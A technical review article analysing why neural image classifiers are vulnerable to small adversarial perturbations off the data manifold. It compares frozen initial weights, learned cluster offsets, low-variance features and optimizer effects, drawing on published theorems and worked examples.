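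When several layers train, a rough estimate suggests that the initial component's influence fades even more slowly. Lyu and Li proved that the length of θ grows like (log t)^(1/L), while the margin grows like log t. Suppose the growth is spread evenly over L layers. An orthogonal perturbation enters through the frozen first-layer weights, then passes through L − 1 layers that have each grown like (log t)^(1/L). The slope in the orthogonal direction therefore grows like (log t)^((L−1)/L), and the distance to the boundary, which is output divided by slope, grows only like (log t)^(1/L). To double that distance, training time must increase from t to t^4 for two layers and to t^8 for three.

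This count is heuristic and assumes that the direction of the trained weights has nearly settled and that the perturbation switches few neurons on or off. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) gives some support for the even split. It shows that in a two-layer network with leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs, each neuron's output weight has the same magnitude as its input weight vector at a KKT point.

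We can check the count for two layers on the same data by adding a trained output weight u, so that the model is u(w₁x₁ + 0.8x₂). If u and w₁ both start at 0.2, they stay equal, and the output q = uw₁ follows dq/dt = 2q/(1 + e^q). Solving this equation gives the times in the last column.

| Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Training time, one layer | Training time, two layers |
|---|---|---|
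| 2.5 | 8 | 13 |
| 5 | 57 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The one-layer times are close to squaring. The two-layer times grow faster than the fourth power because the count leaves out a factor that matters at moderate times. The example has no ReLUs, so it tests the exponents but not the assumption about switching neurons.

### Training that stops

Haldar and colleagues concede that because real training is finite, initialization is "still a factor to consider", but they do not see it as the driving force. Melamed and colleagues rely on finite training when they estimate that, for large d, the margin stops growing while it is still far below the input length.

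For inputs the size of MNIST images, the outcome is less one-sided. Suppose a linear model's inputs have length 28 and all inputs of a class lie along one direction. Longer inputs produce larger gradients, and the output grows like log(784t). If the frozen component has length 0.98, the output must reach about 27 before the distance to the boundary, measured perpendicular to the data, equals the length of the image. This takes a training time of about 10⁹, or a hundred billion steps of size 0.01.

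Ordinary single-precision arithmetic stops the process before it reaches its limit, because a computer rounds away any update smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the weight it changes. For weights of the standard size, 1/28, this happens at an output of around 15, after some 600,000 steps. The perpendicular distance is then a little over half of the image's length, compared with 18% at an output of 5. Long training on such an easy problem would therefore remove most of the weakness that the frozen weights cause at an output of 5.

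Increasing the step size as the loss falls can bring training much closer to the limit. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST and tracked the normalized margin, which is the margin divided by ‖θ‖^L. With a constant step size, it was still rising but had reached only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs (passes through the data). With increasing step sizes, the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ and the normalized margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³. Training and test images were also noticeably farther from the decision boundary.

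A loss of 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ corresponds to a margin of about 1,840. By the rough count, raising the margin from 5 to 1,840 in a network with four trained layers multiplies the orthogonal distance by the fourth root of 368, or about 4.4. The measured gain could come partly from the initialization losing influence, but a larger normalized margin can also increase the distance to the boundary by itself.

Haldar and colleagues stopped training their image classifiers far from this limit. Several finished at a training loss of around 0.02, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of 98%. If the classifiers' vulnerability is unrelated to initialization, the reason cannot be that training converged.

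### Weights learned from cluster offsets

The alternative explanation starts from data that do not fit neatly into a signal subspace. Suppose one scanner digitized all the 3s in a dataset and another all the 5s, and each left its own faint, fixed pattern on every image it scanned. The patterns are unrelated to the digits' shapes, but they predict the label, so a network would learn to use them. An attacker could then subtract one pattern and add the other without changing the digit a person sees.

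Haldar and colleagues model this with K clusters of data, each belonging to one class. The signal, which is the meaningful part of an input, lies in an s-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, leaving g = d − s other directions. Each cluster has its own offset, a random vector whose entries have standard deviation τ, which is added to every input in the cluster. Each input also has a small amount of its own noise. The part of the offset outside the signal subspace has length about τ√g.

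The KKT formula above then gives each neuron weights outside the signal subspace, built from the offsets and the noise. Haldar and colleagues call these weights volatile biases. On ordinary data they act almost like a constant added for each cluster, but an attacker can change the input along their directions.

For a linear model, a short calculation shows how large these weights get. Let the cluster centres be perpendicular to each other, with a signal part of length a and an offset part of length b. The shortest weight vector that gives every centre an output of size q is the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label and by q/(a² + b²). Its part outside the signal subspace has length qb√K/(a² + b²), so an attacker who uses only that part needs a perturbation of length

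(a² + b²)/(b√K)

The output q cancels. The weights learned from offsets grow along with the output, unlike frozen weights, so longer training does not move this boundary farther away. The perturbation is short compared with the input only if there are many clusters and the offsets are not too small. With a = b = 10 and K = 10, its length is 6.3, or 45% of the input's length. If b is 1 instead, its length is 32, about three times the input's length.

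Theorem 4.2 of the paper gives corresponding bounds for a two-layer ReLU network in the limit described by Lyu and Li's theorem. With high probability, every typical input has a perturbation of each kind in the table that flips the prediction. Here c is the share of clusters in the smaller class, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the perturbation, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. All four entries are upper bounds up to a constant factor.

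| Perturbation | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to the signal subspace | s/(cτ√(Kg)) | s√(2 log(2g))/(cgτ) |
| Within the signal subspace | √s/(c√(K(2 + τ²))) | (√s + τ√(2 log(2s)))/(c(2 + τ²)) |

Setting a = √s and b = τ√g in the linear formula reproduces the first entry when the offset is short compared with the signal. The perturbation is proportional to the sum of the offsets outside the signal subspace, each with the sign of its class. It is universal up to sign and depends on the data, not on the random seed.

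The assumptions allow τ² to be at most of order s/d. When τ² is that large, adding pixels without adding signal leaves the ℓ2 bound nearly constant, at about √(s/K)/c, while the change per pixel goes to zero. For s = 100, raising d from 2,000 to 100,000 shrinks the ℓ∞ bound about sixfold. Because τ is in the denominator, a smaller τ makes the bound larger, although the paper states that for smaller τ the perturbation is smaller than the one found by Melamed and colleagues.

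The theorem describes trends at very large sizes. With the constants in the paper's proof, the theorem's condition that the clusters be nearly perpendicular requires s to exceed two million, even for two clusters. Another condition requires offsets with a length greater than 50 outside the signal subspace.

### Two meanings of "off-manifold"

Melamed and colleagues define off-manifold as perpendicular to P, while Haldar and colleagues define it as perpendicular to the signal subspace. The offsets are part of the training inputs, so they lie inside P and inside the span of the training data. A perturbation along an offset is therefore off-manifold only under Haldar and colleagues' definition.

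| Direction | Off-manifold for | Weights after training | Effect of a smaller β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the signal subspace | Neither | Learned from the signal | Indirect, through what the network learns |
| Along the cluster offsets | Haldar and colleagues | Learned from the offsets | Indirect, through what the network learns |
| Perpendicular to every training input | Both | Frozen at their initial values | Shrinks them in proportion |

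Both mechanisms can operate in the same network. Without noise, data with d = 2,000, s = 100 and ten clusters span at most 110 dimensions. Of the 1,900 directions outside the signal subspace, ten then have weights learned from offsets and the other 1,890 have frozen weights. In the linear model with a = b = 10, the learned off-signal part has length 0.16q and the frozen part has length about 0.97 at the standard scale, so the learned part becomes longer once the output q exceeds about 6. With b = 1, the output must exceed about 31.

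The definitions also explain why the two groups could find opposite effects of initialization. In Melamed and colleagues' experiments, smaller initial weights made networks more robust to attacks perpendicular to P, where the projected MNIST images had no offsets for the networks to learn from. Haldar and colleagues built offsets into their simulated data and allowed the attack to use them.

### Simulations with offsets

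Haldar and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with 2,000 neurons on 1,000 simulated points with a signal dimension of 100 and offsets of length about 1 or 10. Training took 1,000 gradient steps of size 0.1. They then increased the strength of a projected gradient attack until accuracy fell to 10%. As d grew, attacks outside the signal subspace could be shorter and still reach this accuracy, consistent with the theorem's trend, and more of the unrestricted attack's perturbation lay outside the subspace. With d fixed at 2,000, raising the signal dimension made the networks more robust.

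One result did not match the theorem. The largest change per coordinate also went to zero for attacks within the signal subspace, where the bound stays constant. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the random way they embedded the signal.

To test the role of initialization, they repeated the experiment with initial weights 100 times smaller, and separately with a weight decay of 0.1 for 500 steps. Both changes improved robustness only slightly, and the vulnerability outside the signal subspace remained similar. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.1, that decay multiplies the frozen weights by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which leaves them at less than 1% of their initial size. Frozen weights therefore cannot account for most of the remaining vulnerability. This is good evidence that learned weights outside the signal subspace matter in data of this kind, but it does not show that natural images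 contain offsets of the same strength.

### Padded digits and larger photographs

Haldar and colleagues next increased d for real images by surrounding MNIST digits with grey pixels of value 0.5, which leaves the distances between images unchanged. A border three pixels wide turns a 28 × 28 image into a 34 × 34 one and raises d from 784 to 1,156. A border of width p adds 4p² + 112p pixels. The paper gives 4p² + 2p, which would be 42 pixels for p = 3 instead of 372.

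A convolutional network was trained for ten epochs at each border width, with 30 repetitions. Wider borders made the networks easier to attack, and the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool them levelled off. Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format as MNIST, showed the same pattern for ℓ∞ attacks.

The result fits the theorem's trend, but the theorem assumes a different kind of offset from the grey border. The border is identical in every image, so it carries no information about the class, and its contributions to the theorem's perturbation cancel when each class has the same number of clusters.

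The frozen-weight explanation makes much the same prediction. In a fully connected network, training would change only the sum of each neuron's 372 border weights and leave 371 directions frozen. Adding these to the 65 to 140 frozen directions of raw MNIST raises the length of the orthogonal component, √(ℓ/d), from 0.29–0.42 to 0.61–0.66. This length approaches 1 as the border widens, so the component's effect would also level off. The exact conservation proof does not apply to the network in the experiment, which was convolutional and trained with Adam, but the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

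Haldar and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, to tell dogs from churches in photographs rescaled to 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. All networks trained for 20 epochs and reached 99% accuracy. Under attacks that could change each colour value by up to 16/255, accuracy fell further at higher resolution.

In a linear model, learned weights that form the same pattern at every resolution would not make larger images more vulnerable to a fixed change per pixel, as with Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits. Frozen weights at the standard scale would, because the effect of such a change through them grows like √d when most directions are frozen. Learned offsets would also increase vulnerability per pixel. The network may also have learned different features, since a filter of fixed size covers a smaller part of the scene in a larger image.

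### Limits that are non-robust from any starting point

Even if a network forgot its initial weights completely, it could still be vulnerable. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove this for training points of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to each other. Their theorem covers every KKT point of the margin problem for a two-layer ReLU network of any width, so it holds from any initialization that leads to zero loss. For n training points, with a share of at least c in each class, the perturbation

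z = η × (sum of yⱼxⱼ over all training points)

flips the prediction for every training example, added for one class and subtracted for the other. Here η is a positive constant that sets the length, which is at most of order √(d/n)/c. The perturbation is a sum of training inputs, so it lies entirely within the span of the data, where weights do learn.

Vardi and colleagues construct a network that classifies the same points and resists such perturbations. It has a separate neuron for each training point, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron inactive on all the others. When the points are nearly perpendicular, flipping a prediction takes a perturbation of size about √d/4 or more.

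Margin maximization favours a different network because sharing neurons takes smaller weights. Suppose the points are perpendicular to each other and each class has n/2 of them. One neuron per class can produce an output of size 1 on all of that class's points with a weight vector of length √(n/(2d)). Separate neurons without biases each need a weight vector of length 1/√d, but each class needs n/2 of them, so their lengths add up to n/(2√d). The shared neurons therefore need less weight in total, but they respond more steeply to a perturbation that combines all the training points. For d = 784 and n = 260, a perturbation along z of length about 1.7, or 6% of the input's length, brings the shared network's output to zero. The robust construction withstands perturbations of length up to about 7.

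The theorem allows at most about d/(3p) training points, where p is the largest dot product between two of them (one is added to both d and p, which keeps the bound finite for perpendicular points). For random points on a sphere, this is only around √d/log d examples. In an extension, the limit applies only to the examples exactly on the margin. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation changed almost all predicted labels even when the dataset was much larger than the input dimension, and that network width did not affect the size of the perturbation. Theorem 5.1 by Melamed and colleagues has no such limit on the number of examples.

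*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to clusters of data with nearly perpendicular centres. The limiting networks classify new examples from the clusters correctly, but they have adversarial perturbations much shorter than √d, even though robust networks exist. Haldar and colleagues proved Theorem 4.2 by adding the offsets to this proof, and their bound within the signal subspace has the same rate.

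In both theorems, the perturbation depends only on the data, so the same perturbation works on networks trained from different seeds. Frozen weights cannot explain this, so testing an off-manifold perturbation on a second, independently initialized network is a simple way to estimate how much of its effect comes from learned weights.

Whether training converges to a vulnerable classifier also depends on the activation function. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) study the same kind of clustered data but replace the ReLU with a polynomial version of it. Neurons then tend to align with individual cluster centres instead of averaging over a class, and the resulting classifier withstands attacks of constant radius. In their experiments on real datasets, shallow networks with the modified activation were much more robust than ordinary ReLU networks.

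## Data that lie only approximately in a subspace

Raw MNIST varies at least a little in most directions. Gradient descent changes the weights only slowly along directions with little variance, so how much of their initial values remains depends on how long training lasts. The values that replace them can also be worse than the initial ones.

### Learning speed along each direction

Advani and Saxe's formula for learning speeds has a step-by-step counterpart. Suppose a linear model trains on half the squared error, averaged over n examples. Let v be a principal direction of the inputs, and let λ be the average of (v · x)² over the training set, which is the variance along v if the data have mean zero. The gradient along v equals λ times the gap between the current weight in that direction and its best value. One step of size η therefore multiplies the gap by

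1 − ηλ

This factor depends on the square of the data's spread along v, because a small spread has two effects. Inputs that vary little along v contribute little to the gradient in that direction, and the weight along v has little influence on the errors that drive the gradient. If the data are ten times narrower in one direction, learning there is a hundred times slower. The table uses a step size of 0.5.

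| Variance along v | Steps to halve the gap | Share of the gap left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 138 | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 1,386 | 0.7% |
| 0.0001 | 13,863 | 61% |
| 0.00001 | 138,629 | 95% |
| 0 | never | 100% |

A larger step size does not help much. If η exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the largest variance, the gap in that direction grows at every step. The largest variance therefore limits how fast the gaps in all the other directions can shrink.

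On MNIST, the 86 leading components carry 90% of the variance, or about 1% each on average. The other 558 to 633 directions with any variance share the remaining 10%, so weights along them change about 60 times more slowly on average, and far more slowly along those with the least variance.

He et al. illustrate the extreme case with an MNIST classifier that reaches 98.14% test accuracy. When they changed its first-layer weights along the direction of least variance, its output on an image of a 2 stayed the same. The output changed only when they also moved the image in that direction. They report that the largest variance is 5.26 × 10¹⁶ times the smallest. This ratio probably reflects rounding error, because the dead pixels alone give MNIST 65 directions of exactly zero variance.

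### Long training can fit noise

In the noisy version of He and colleagues' model, each input has a part x_P inside P plus noise with standard deviation σ_⊥ in every perpendicular direction. The labels still depend only on x_P, so the ideal perpendicular weight is zero, but with finite data the weight that minimizes the training loss is not.

Let r be the typical size of the errors that remain after the model has made the best use of x_P. Such errors occur even with noiseless labels if the true relationship is curved and the model is linear. Over n examples, their average product with independent noise of unit size is around r/√n, by chance. The noise in the inputs is smaller than that by a factor of σ_⊥, so the model needs a correspondingly larger weight to exploit the accidental correlation. The fitted weight in each perpendicular direction is therefore about

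r/(σ_⊥√n)

Theorem 2.1 gives a bound of this form for linear networks of any depth, with high probability when n is large enough. About 1/σ_⊥² examples are enough to keep the fitted weight bounded, but making it small takes more. A corollary gives a bound proportional to δ for labels that differ from a linear function by at most δ. In one of the paper's examples, with σ_⊥ = 0.1, n = 10,000 and the target x + 0.1 sin(πx), the fitted weight is 0.0066, compared with a typical value of 0.0044 from the estimate above.

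The fitted weight can easily exceed the initial one. For d = 784, a standard initial weight is about 0.036. If r = 1, σ_⊥ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the fitted weight is about 1, which is 28 times larger. Long training would need more than r²d/σ_⊥² examples, or 7.8 million here, to reduce the typical perpendicular weight below its initial size.

Theorem 2.2 gives convergence rates of order σ_⊥² in the perpendicular directions near the solution, provided that σ_⊥ is much larger than 1/√n. Training time therefore grows as 1/σ_⊥². In the example with a fitted weight of 1 and a step size of 0.5, the weight moves from 0.036 to only 0.08 in the first 1,000 steps, then reaches 0.52 after 14,000 steps and 0.99 after 100,000. The weight is still mostly determined by initialization after a short run, and further training gradually fits it to noise.

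Early stopping helps in this example because the fitted weight is larger than the initial weight. When there are enough examples to make the fitted weight small, stopping early preserves an initial weight that further training would remove. He et al. recommend early stopping only when the fitted weight is larger.

They also suggest that minibatches could speed up learning, because their bound on the slowest rates for a small batch is of order σ_⊥ instead of σ_⊥². But this bound is only an upper limit. For a linear model, the average minibatch step equals the full gradient step, so the average weight converges no faster. In their test with a six-layer linear network and σ_⊥ = 0.05, the perpendicular weights converged slowly with both full gradients and minibatches of 50.

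Theorem 2.3 shows a separate delay in deep linear networks, whose layers multiply together into a single weight vector w. If w has length ε, moving it by ε/2 takes time at least proportional to ε^(2/L − 1), where L is the number of layers. With ten layers, dividing the starting length by ten multiplies this minimum time by about six. Starting far from zero may not avoid the delay. When He and colleagues started a ten-layer network at (−2, 1), training first drew the weights towards the origin, where they stayed for about 60,000 iterations.

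### ReLU networks and deliberate noise

For ReLU networks, He and colleagues measured the average squared change in output when an input moves off P. They generated inputs with three dimensions inside P and up to ten outside it, and trained for 100 epochs in minibatches of 50. The squared change fell roughly as

1/(σ_⊥² nᵇ)

with b between 0.33 and 0.46, compared with b = 1 for linear networks. The exponent was slightly higher for networks with six layers than for those with two, and it didn't depend on the number of perpendicular dimensions. At b = 0.4, reducing the squared change tenfold takes about 316 times as many examples, whereas a linear network needs ten times as many.

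The experiment does not separate the two sources of perpendicular weight. All perpendicular weights started at 1, which is large, and 100 epochs may be too few to remove them when σ_⊥ is small. Since the number of epochs was fixed, larger datasets also meant more training steps, so some of the improvement with n may come from longer training.

These results suggest adding noise to clean data so that the perpendicular weights receive a gradient. For a linear model, drawing fresh noise of standard deviation σ_⊥ in the perpendicular directions at every step adds ½σ_⊥²‖w_⊥‖² to the average loss. This is weight decay of strength σ_⊥² on the weights that would otherwise stay at their initial values, and the model has no fixed noise to fit. If each training example keeps the same noise throughout, as in He and colleagues' set-up, the accidental correlations remain.

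Someone who doesn't know P has to add noise, of size σ, in every direction. The noise inside P moves each input without changing its label, which blurs the function the network should learn. He and colleagues estimate that this adds an error of order σ² on the data, while sensitivity off the data falls as 1/(σ²nᵇ). Ignoring constants, the sum of the two is smallest when σ⁴ = 1/nᵇ, and this minimum shrinks as n^(−b/2). Halving it takes four times as many examples when b = 1 and 32 times as many when b = 0.4.

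On a curved manifold, even noise perpendicular to the surface can, beyond a distance called the reach, leave a point equally close to two parts of the surface with different labels.

### Low-variance features that the classifier needs

Low-variance directions may contain useful information as well as noise. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of classifying birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. In these cases, the presence of a beak distinguishes the bird from the insect. If the beak feature has low variance, gradient descent learns it late, and until then the decision boundary passes close to some of the animals.

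In this paper, "off-manifold" means low-variance, which differs from both definitions in the previous section. The high-variance part of each input is uniformly distributed in one of two overlapping cubes, one per class, with d − ℓ dimensions and standard deviation σ_P. The low-variance part lies in one of two small, non-overlapping cubes with ℓ dimensions and standard deviation σ_⊥. The classes are therefore separable only if the classifier uses the low-variance part.

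The fraction of the data in the overlap, ν, determines how much depends on that part. If the cubes have side a and each extends a distance k past zero toward the other, then ν = (2k/a)^(d−ℓ). (The paper omits the factor of 2.) This fraction shrinks quickly as dimensions are added. In 32 dimensions, cubes that overlap by 90% along every axis have only 3% of their data in the overlap.

Three theorems cover logistic regression and a two-layer linear network whose layers train alternately, with an extra step that keeps the first layer's columns orthogonal:

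- **Theorem 4.1** shows that each step lowers the loss through both groups of weights, by at least an amount proportional to the squared gradient divided by σ_P². In the high-variance directions, examples from the overlap pull against the others, which weakens the gradient.
- **Theorem 4.2** gives the number of steps needed to bring the weights within a distance δ of the best ones. For the high-variance weights, it is proportional to the logarithm of the initial distance divided by δ. For the low-variance weights, it is larger by a factor of (σ_P/σ_⊥)².
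- **Theorem 4.3** concerns the loss. Training quickly reaches a threshold of about ν log 2, which is the best loss available from the high-variance part alone, but the factor (σ_P/σ_⊥)² applies below it.

If ν = 3%, the threshold is about 0.02. A loss that low looks like convergence even though training may have barely changed the low-variance weights.

The paper states the step counts as necessary, but its proofs only show that they are sufficient. The difference matters because the speed along a direction depends on the data's average squared component there, which includes the distance between the class means. If the means are at ±0.1 along some direction and σ_⊥ is 0.01, the average squared component is 0.0101, while σ_⊥² is 0.0001. Gradient descent then learns this useful low-variance feature about a hundred times faster than the factor suggests, and learning doesn't stall as σ_⊥ goes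 to zero. In the remaining low-variance directions, learning is as slow as the factor suggests, but the best weight is close to zero, so slow convergence means that useless initial weights linger, as they do in the directions that gradient descent never trains.

### The margin can only be as wide as the gap

A small version of the bird example shows the effect of longer training. The wing feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label for 90% of the animals. The beak feature is 0.1 for birds and −0.1 for insects. A linear model starts with zero weights and trains on the squared loss with a step size of 0.5.

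| Steps | Weights (wing, beak) | Distance to the boundary, typical 90% | Distance to the boundary, other 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.78, 0.24) | 0.99 | misclassified |
| 400 | (0.39, 5.1) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | (0.13, 8.3) | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 3,000 | (0.00, 10.0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model first classifies every animal correctly after about 330 steps. From then on, the boundary moves away from the unusual animals, as Haldar and colleagues predict, but it also moves closer to the typical ones. Between steps 400 and 1,000, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% under perturbations of length 0.05 but falls from 90% to zero under perturbations of length 0.15. Some birds and insects are only 0.2 apart, so no classifier that gets all of them right can keep every animal more than 0.1 from the boundary.

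Tanay and Griffin found a similar conflict when they replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white classification problem with random noise. Even the best classifier would then have an error of 2.5%. A regularized SVM kept its weight vector within 3 degrees of the ideal direction. Without regularization, the SVM fitted every training image, but its weight vector was 87 degrees away from the ideal direction and strong adversarial examples appeared. The unregularized SVM is the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent on the logistic loss also approaches after long enough training. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) shows the same effect with a single awkward data point. With enough regularization, that point doesn't tilt the classifier's boundary.

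Further convergence therefore improves robustness only if the low-variance features separate the classes by more than the attacker can move the input. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge the theorems in which maximum-margin networks are not robust, but argue that the perturbations in those theorems are comparable in strength to the signal and visible to people.

### Long training and second-order optimizers

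Haldar and colleagues tested their account by training small convolutional networks on unperturbed images and attacking them after every epoch with changes of up to ε per pixel. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, and test accuracy hardly changed after that. But accuracy under attack kept rising over 1,000 epochs at every attack strength.

It rose faster when they combined Adam with KFAC, which approximates a second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. For the squared loss, Newton's method divides the step along each principal direction by the variance λ in that direction, so one full step closes every gap. Practical versions add a small damping constant c to the variance, so each step closes a share λ/(λ + c) of the gap. With c = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001, the gap halves in about 7 steps instead of 14,000.

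| Dataset | Training | Attack strength ε | Accuracy under attack | Earlier results that the paper cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam with KFAC, 1,000 epochs | 0.3 | about 80% | 3.5% with standard training |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adam with KFAC, 1,000 epochs | 0.3 | about 40% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam, 4,000 epochs | 8/255 | about 60% | 0% with standard training, 47% with adversarial training |

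The CIFAR-10 result would mean that very long training alone gives more robustness than adversarial training, so the strength of the attack needs checking. The attack took steps of 2/255, and only enough of them to cover the distance ε, which is four steps when ε is 8/255. It used a single restart, so it had little chance to recover from a poor starting point or steps in a bad direction. Very long training may also weaken the attack by making the network's outputs large. If the output for the correct class exceeds the others by more than about 100, the gradient of the loss rounds to zero in single precision, and the attack stops moving even if an adversarial example is nearby. The accuracies in the table are therefore upper limits, and a stronger attack could lower them considerably.

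The gains, if they are real, could have a cause other than low-variance features. Long training also makes the frozen weights less important relative to the trained ones, which would produce the same upward trend. The faster rise with KFAC is more specific evidence for low-variance features, although KFAC may also speed up the growth of the trained weights.

Second-order methods do not help in directions of exactly zero variance. The gradient there is zero and stays zero when divided by a damping constant, so w_⊥ keeps its initial value unless another part of the optimizer, such as Adam's rescaling, changes it. In noisy directions, second-order methods fit the noise sooner than gradient descent does.

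### Batch normalization

Adding batch normalization removed the benefit of long training on all three datasets. This technique rescales each neuron's input to mean zero and variance one within a minibatch, then multiplies it by a trained factor. Haldar and colleagues attribute the result to an effect found in earlier work on simple models, where batch normalization tends to produce equal margins for all training examples rather than the largest possible minimum margin. The published version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026), describes the result more cautiously as an "auxiliary empirical finding".

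Frozen weights are another possible explanation. Take a normalized linear model, f(x) = γ(w · x)/s, where s is the standard deviation of w · x over the training data and γ is the trained factor. For data in P with mean zero, rescaling w_P changes nothing, so gradient descent with tiny steps keeps the length of w_P constant. The length of w_⊥ is also constant. The output can grow only through γ, which amplifies both parts equally, so the perpendicular distance to the boundary, |w_P · x|/‖w_⊥‖, no longer increases with the output. With 32 data dimensions out of 784 and standard initial weights, this distance cannot exceed about 21% of the input's length. The networks in the experiment were convolutional and trained with Adam, so this calculation may not apply to them.

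### Adversarial training as added variance

Haldar and colleagues also use learning speed to explain why adversarial training works. Perturbed inputs vary more in the narrow directions, so gradient descent learns the weights in those directions faster. If perturbations raised the variance in some direction from 0.0001 to 0.09, the gap would halve in about 15 steps instead of 14,000.

However, adversarial perturbations follow the network's current gradient, so they don't spread evenly over all directions. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) argues that adversarial training suppresses sensitivity along the attacked direction and shifts what remains into others. The total sensitivity can still fall well below that of a normally trained network. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) analyses the exact course of adversarial training with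 stochastic gradient descent, including on data whose variances follow a power law. This gradual decline in variance is closer to real images than a sharp division into wide and narrow directions.

### Why PCA does not make networks robust

Haldar and colleagues argue in an earlier paper, as do Melamed and colleagues, that unused dimensions make networks vulnerable. Removing those dimensions with PCA should then make networks robust, but Haldar and colleagues write that in practice it doesn't, and they start from this puzzle. They cite only two studies as evidence, one on time series and one titled *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, a title that suggests at least partial success.

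Testing the frozen-weight argument requires making PCA part of the classifier. Melamed and colleagues projected the training images onto 32 components but still gave the network all 784 pixel values. This setup guarantees frozen weights. If the network receives only the 32 component values, it has no weights for the other 752 directions, and PCA removes any perturbation in those directions before it reaches the network.

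For a linear model, removing w_⊥ lengthens the shortest adversarial perturbation by a factor of ‖w‖/‖w_P‖. With a frozen component of length 0.98, this factor is 2.2 if the trained component has length 0.5, but only 1.11 if it has length 2. A small benefit from PCA would therefore mean most of the vulnerability comes from weights inside the retained subspace. The frozen weights could still be enough to make the original network vulnerable by themselves, but removing them would leave a short adversarial perturbation within that subspace.

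Haldar and colleagues attribute the remaining vulnerability to slow learning within the retained subspace. But PCA discards the slowest directions. On MNIST, keeping 95% of the variance takes 153 components, and the last 67 have on average about 14 times less variance than the first 86. Ordinary training can easily overcome a delay of that size. Unless the few narrowest retained components matter a great deal, the vulnerability more likely comes from learned weights that are non-robust even at convergence.

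Low-dimensional representations inside a network may have a different effect from low-dimensional inputs. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) trains networks layer by layer and links their robustness to hidden representations that become lower-dimensional with depth. In such a network, training can shape how each layer responds to small changes, whereas PCA ignores the labels and chooses directions only by variance. A small change along a high-variance direction can still flip the prediction.

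## Adam, sign descent and other optimizers

The proof that w_⊥ never changes requires every update to be a weighted sum of training inputs. Adam doesn't meet this requirement because it rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. Without weight decay, it leaves the random initial component in place and adds a second component perpendicular to P.

### Steps that leave the span

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average a of the gradient and a running average b of the squared gradient. It then changes the weight by

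−η a / (√b + 10⁻⁸)

RMSProp is similar to Adam but divides the current gradient by √b, rather than a running average of gradients. Sign descent simplifies both methods by keeping no memory of earlier gradients, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly η. Adam's first step is practically a sign descent step, because √b equals |a| at that point.

Suppose all training inputs lie along the direction (1, 0.1). Every gradient is then a multiple of (1, 0.1), so a gradient descent step has no perpendicular component. A sign descent step is ±η(1, 1). Its component along the perpendicular direction (−0.1, 1)/√1.01 has length 0.9η/√1.01, or about 0.9η.

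Smaller steps don't reduce the total drift. Each sign step also moves the weights by 1.09η along the data, so the orthogonal component changes by 0.82 for every unit the trained component moves. For example, a linear model starts at zero and is trained to output 1 at (1, 0.1). Gradient descent ends at the minimum-norm solution, (0.99, 0.10). Sign descent with small steps ends near (0.91, 0.91), with an orthogonal component of 0.81, so starting from zero no longer prevents off-manifold sensitivity.

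Adam ends at the same point if it converges. The two coordinates of the gradient are always in the ratio 1 to 0.1, so the coordinates of a are in that ratio too, as are those of √b. Dividing a by √b therefore gives equal steps in both coordinates. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) separates Adam into a sign part and a part that adapts to the variance of each coordinate's gradient. In this example the relative variance is the same in both coordinates, so the sign part causes all of the drift.

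The drift depends on how the data line up with the pixel axes.

| Data along | Orthogonal part of a sign step | Orthogonal drift per unit of movement along the data |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.001) | 1.00η | 1.00 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.90η | 0.82 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.45η | 0.33 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose P has 32 dimensions out of 784 and a random orientation, so that the entries of a gradient look like normal random numbers. A sign step then has length 28η, and its component perpendicular to P has length about 17η. At η = 0.001, about 60 steps with constant signs would add a drift of length 0.98, equal to that of the frozen component. Adam takes smaller steps when successive gradients disagree, so its real drift may be slower.

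### Pixels that stay frozen under Adam

The weight on an always-zero pixel keeps its initial value under Adam too. Its gradient is zero at every step, so both running averages are zero and the update is 0/10⁻⁸ = 0.

Adam also preserves the initial difference between the weights of two pixels that are always equal, because the weights receive identical gradients and Adam computes identical steps for them. The 4,999 frozen differences in Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white images would therefore keep their initial values under Adam, as would the 371 frozen directions of a grey border around MNIST digits in a fully connected network. Other linear dependences between pixels don't have this effect. If one pixel is always a tenth as bright as its neighbour, the data lie along (1, 0.1) in those two coordinates, and Adam changes the weights' component orthogonal to that direction.

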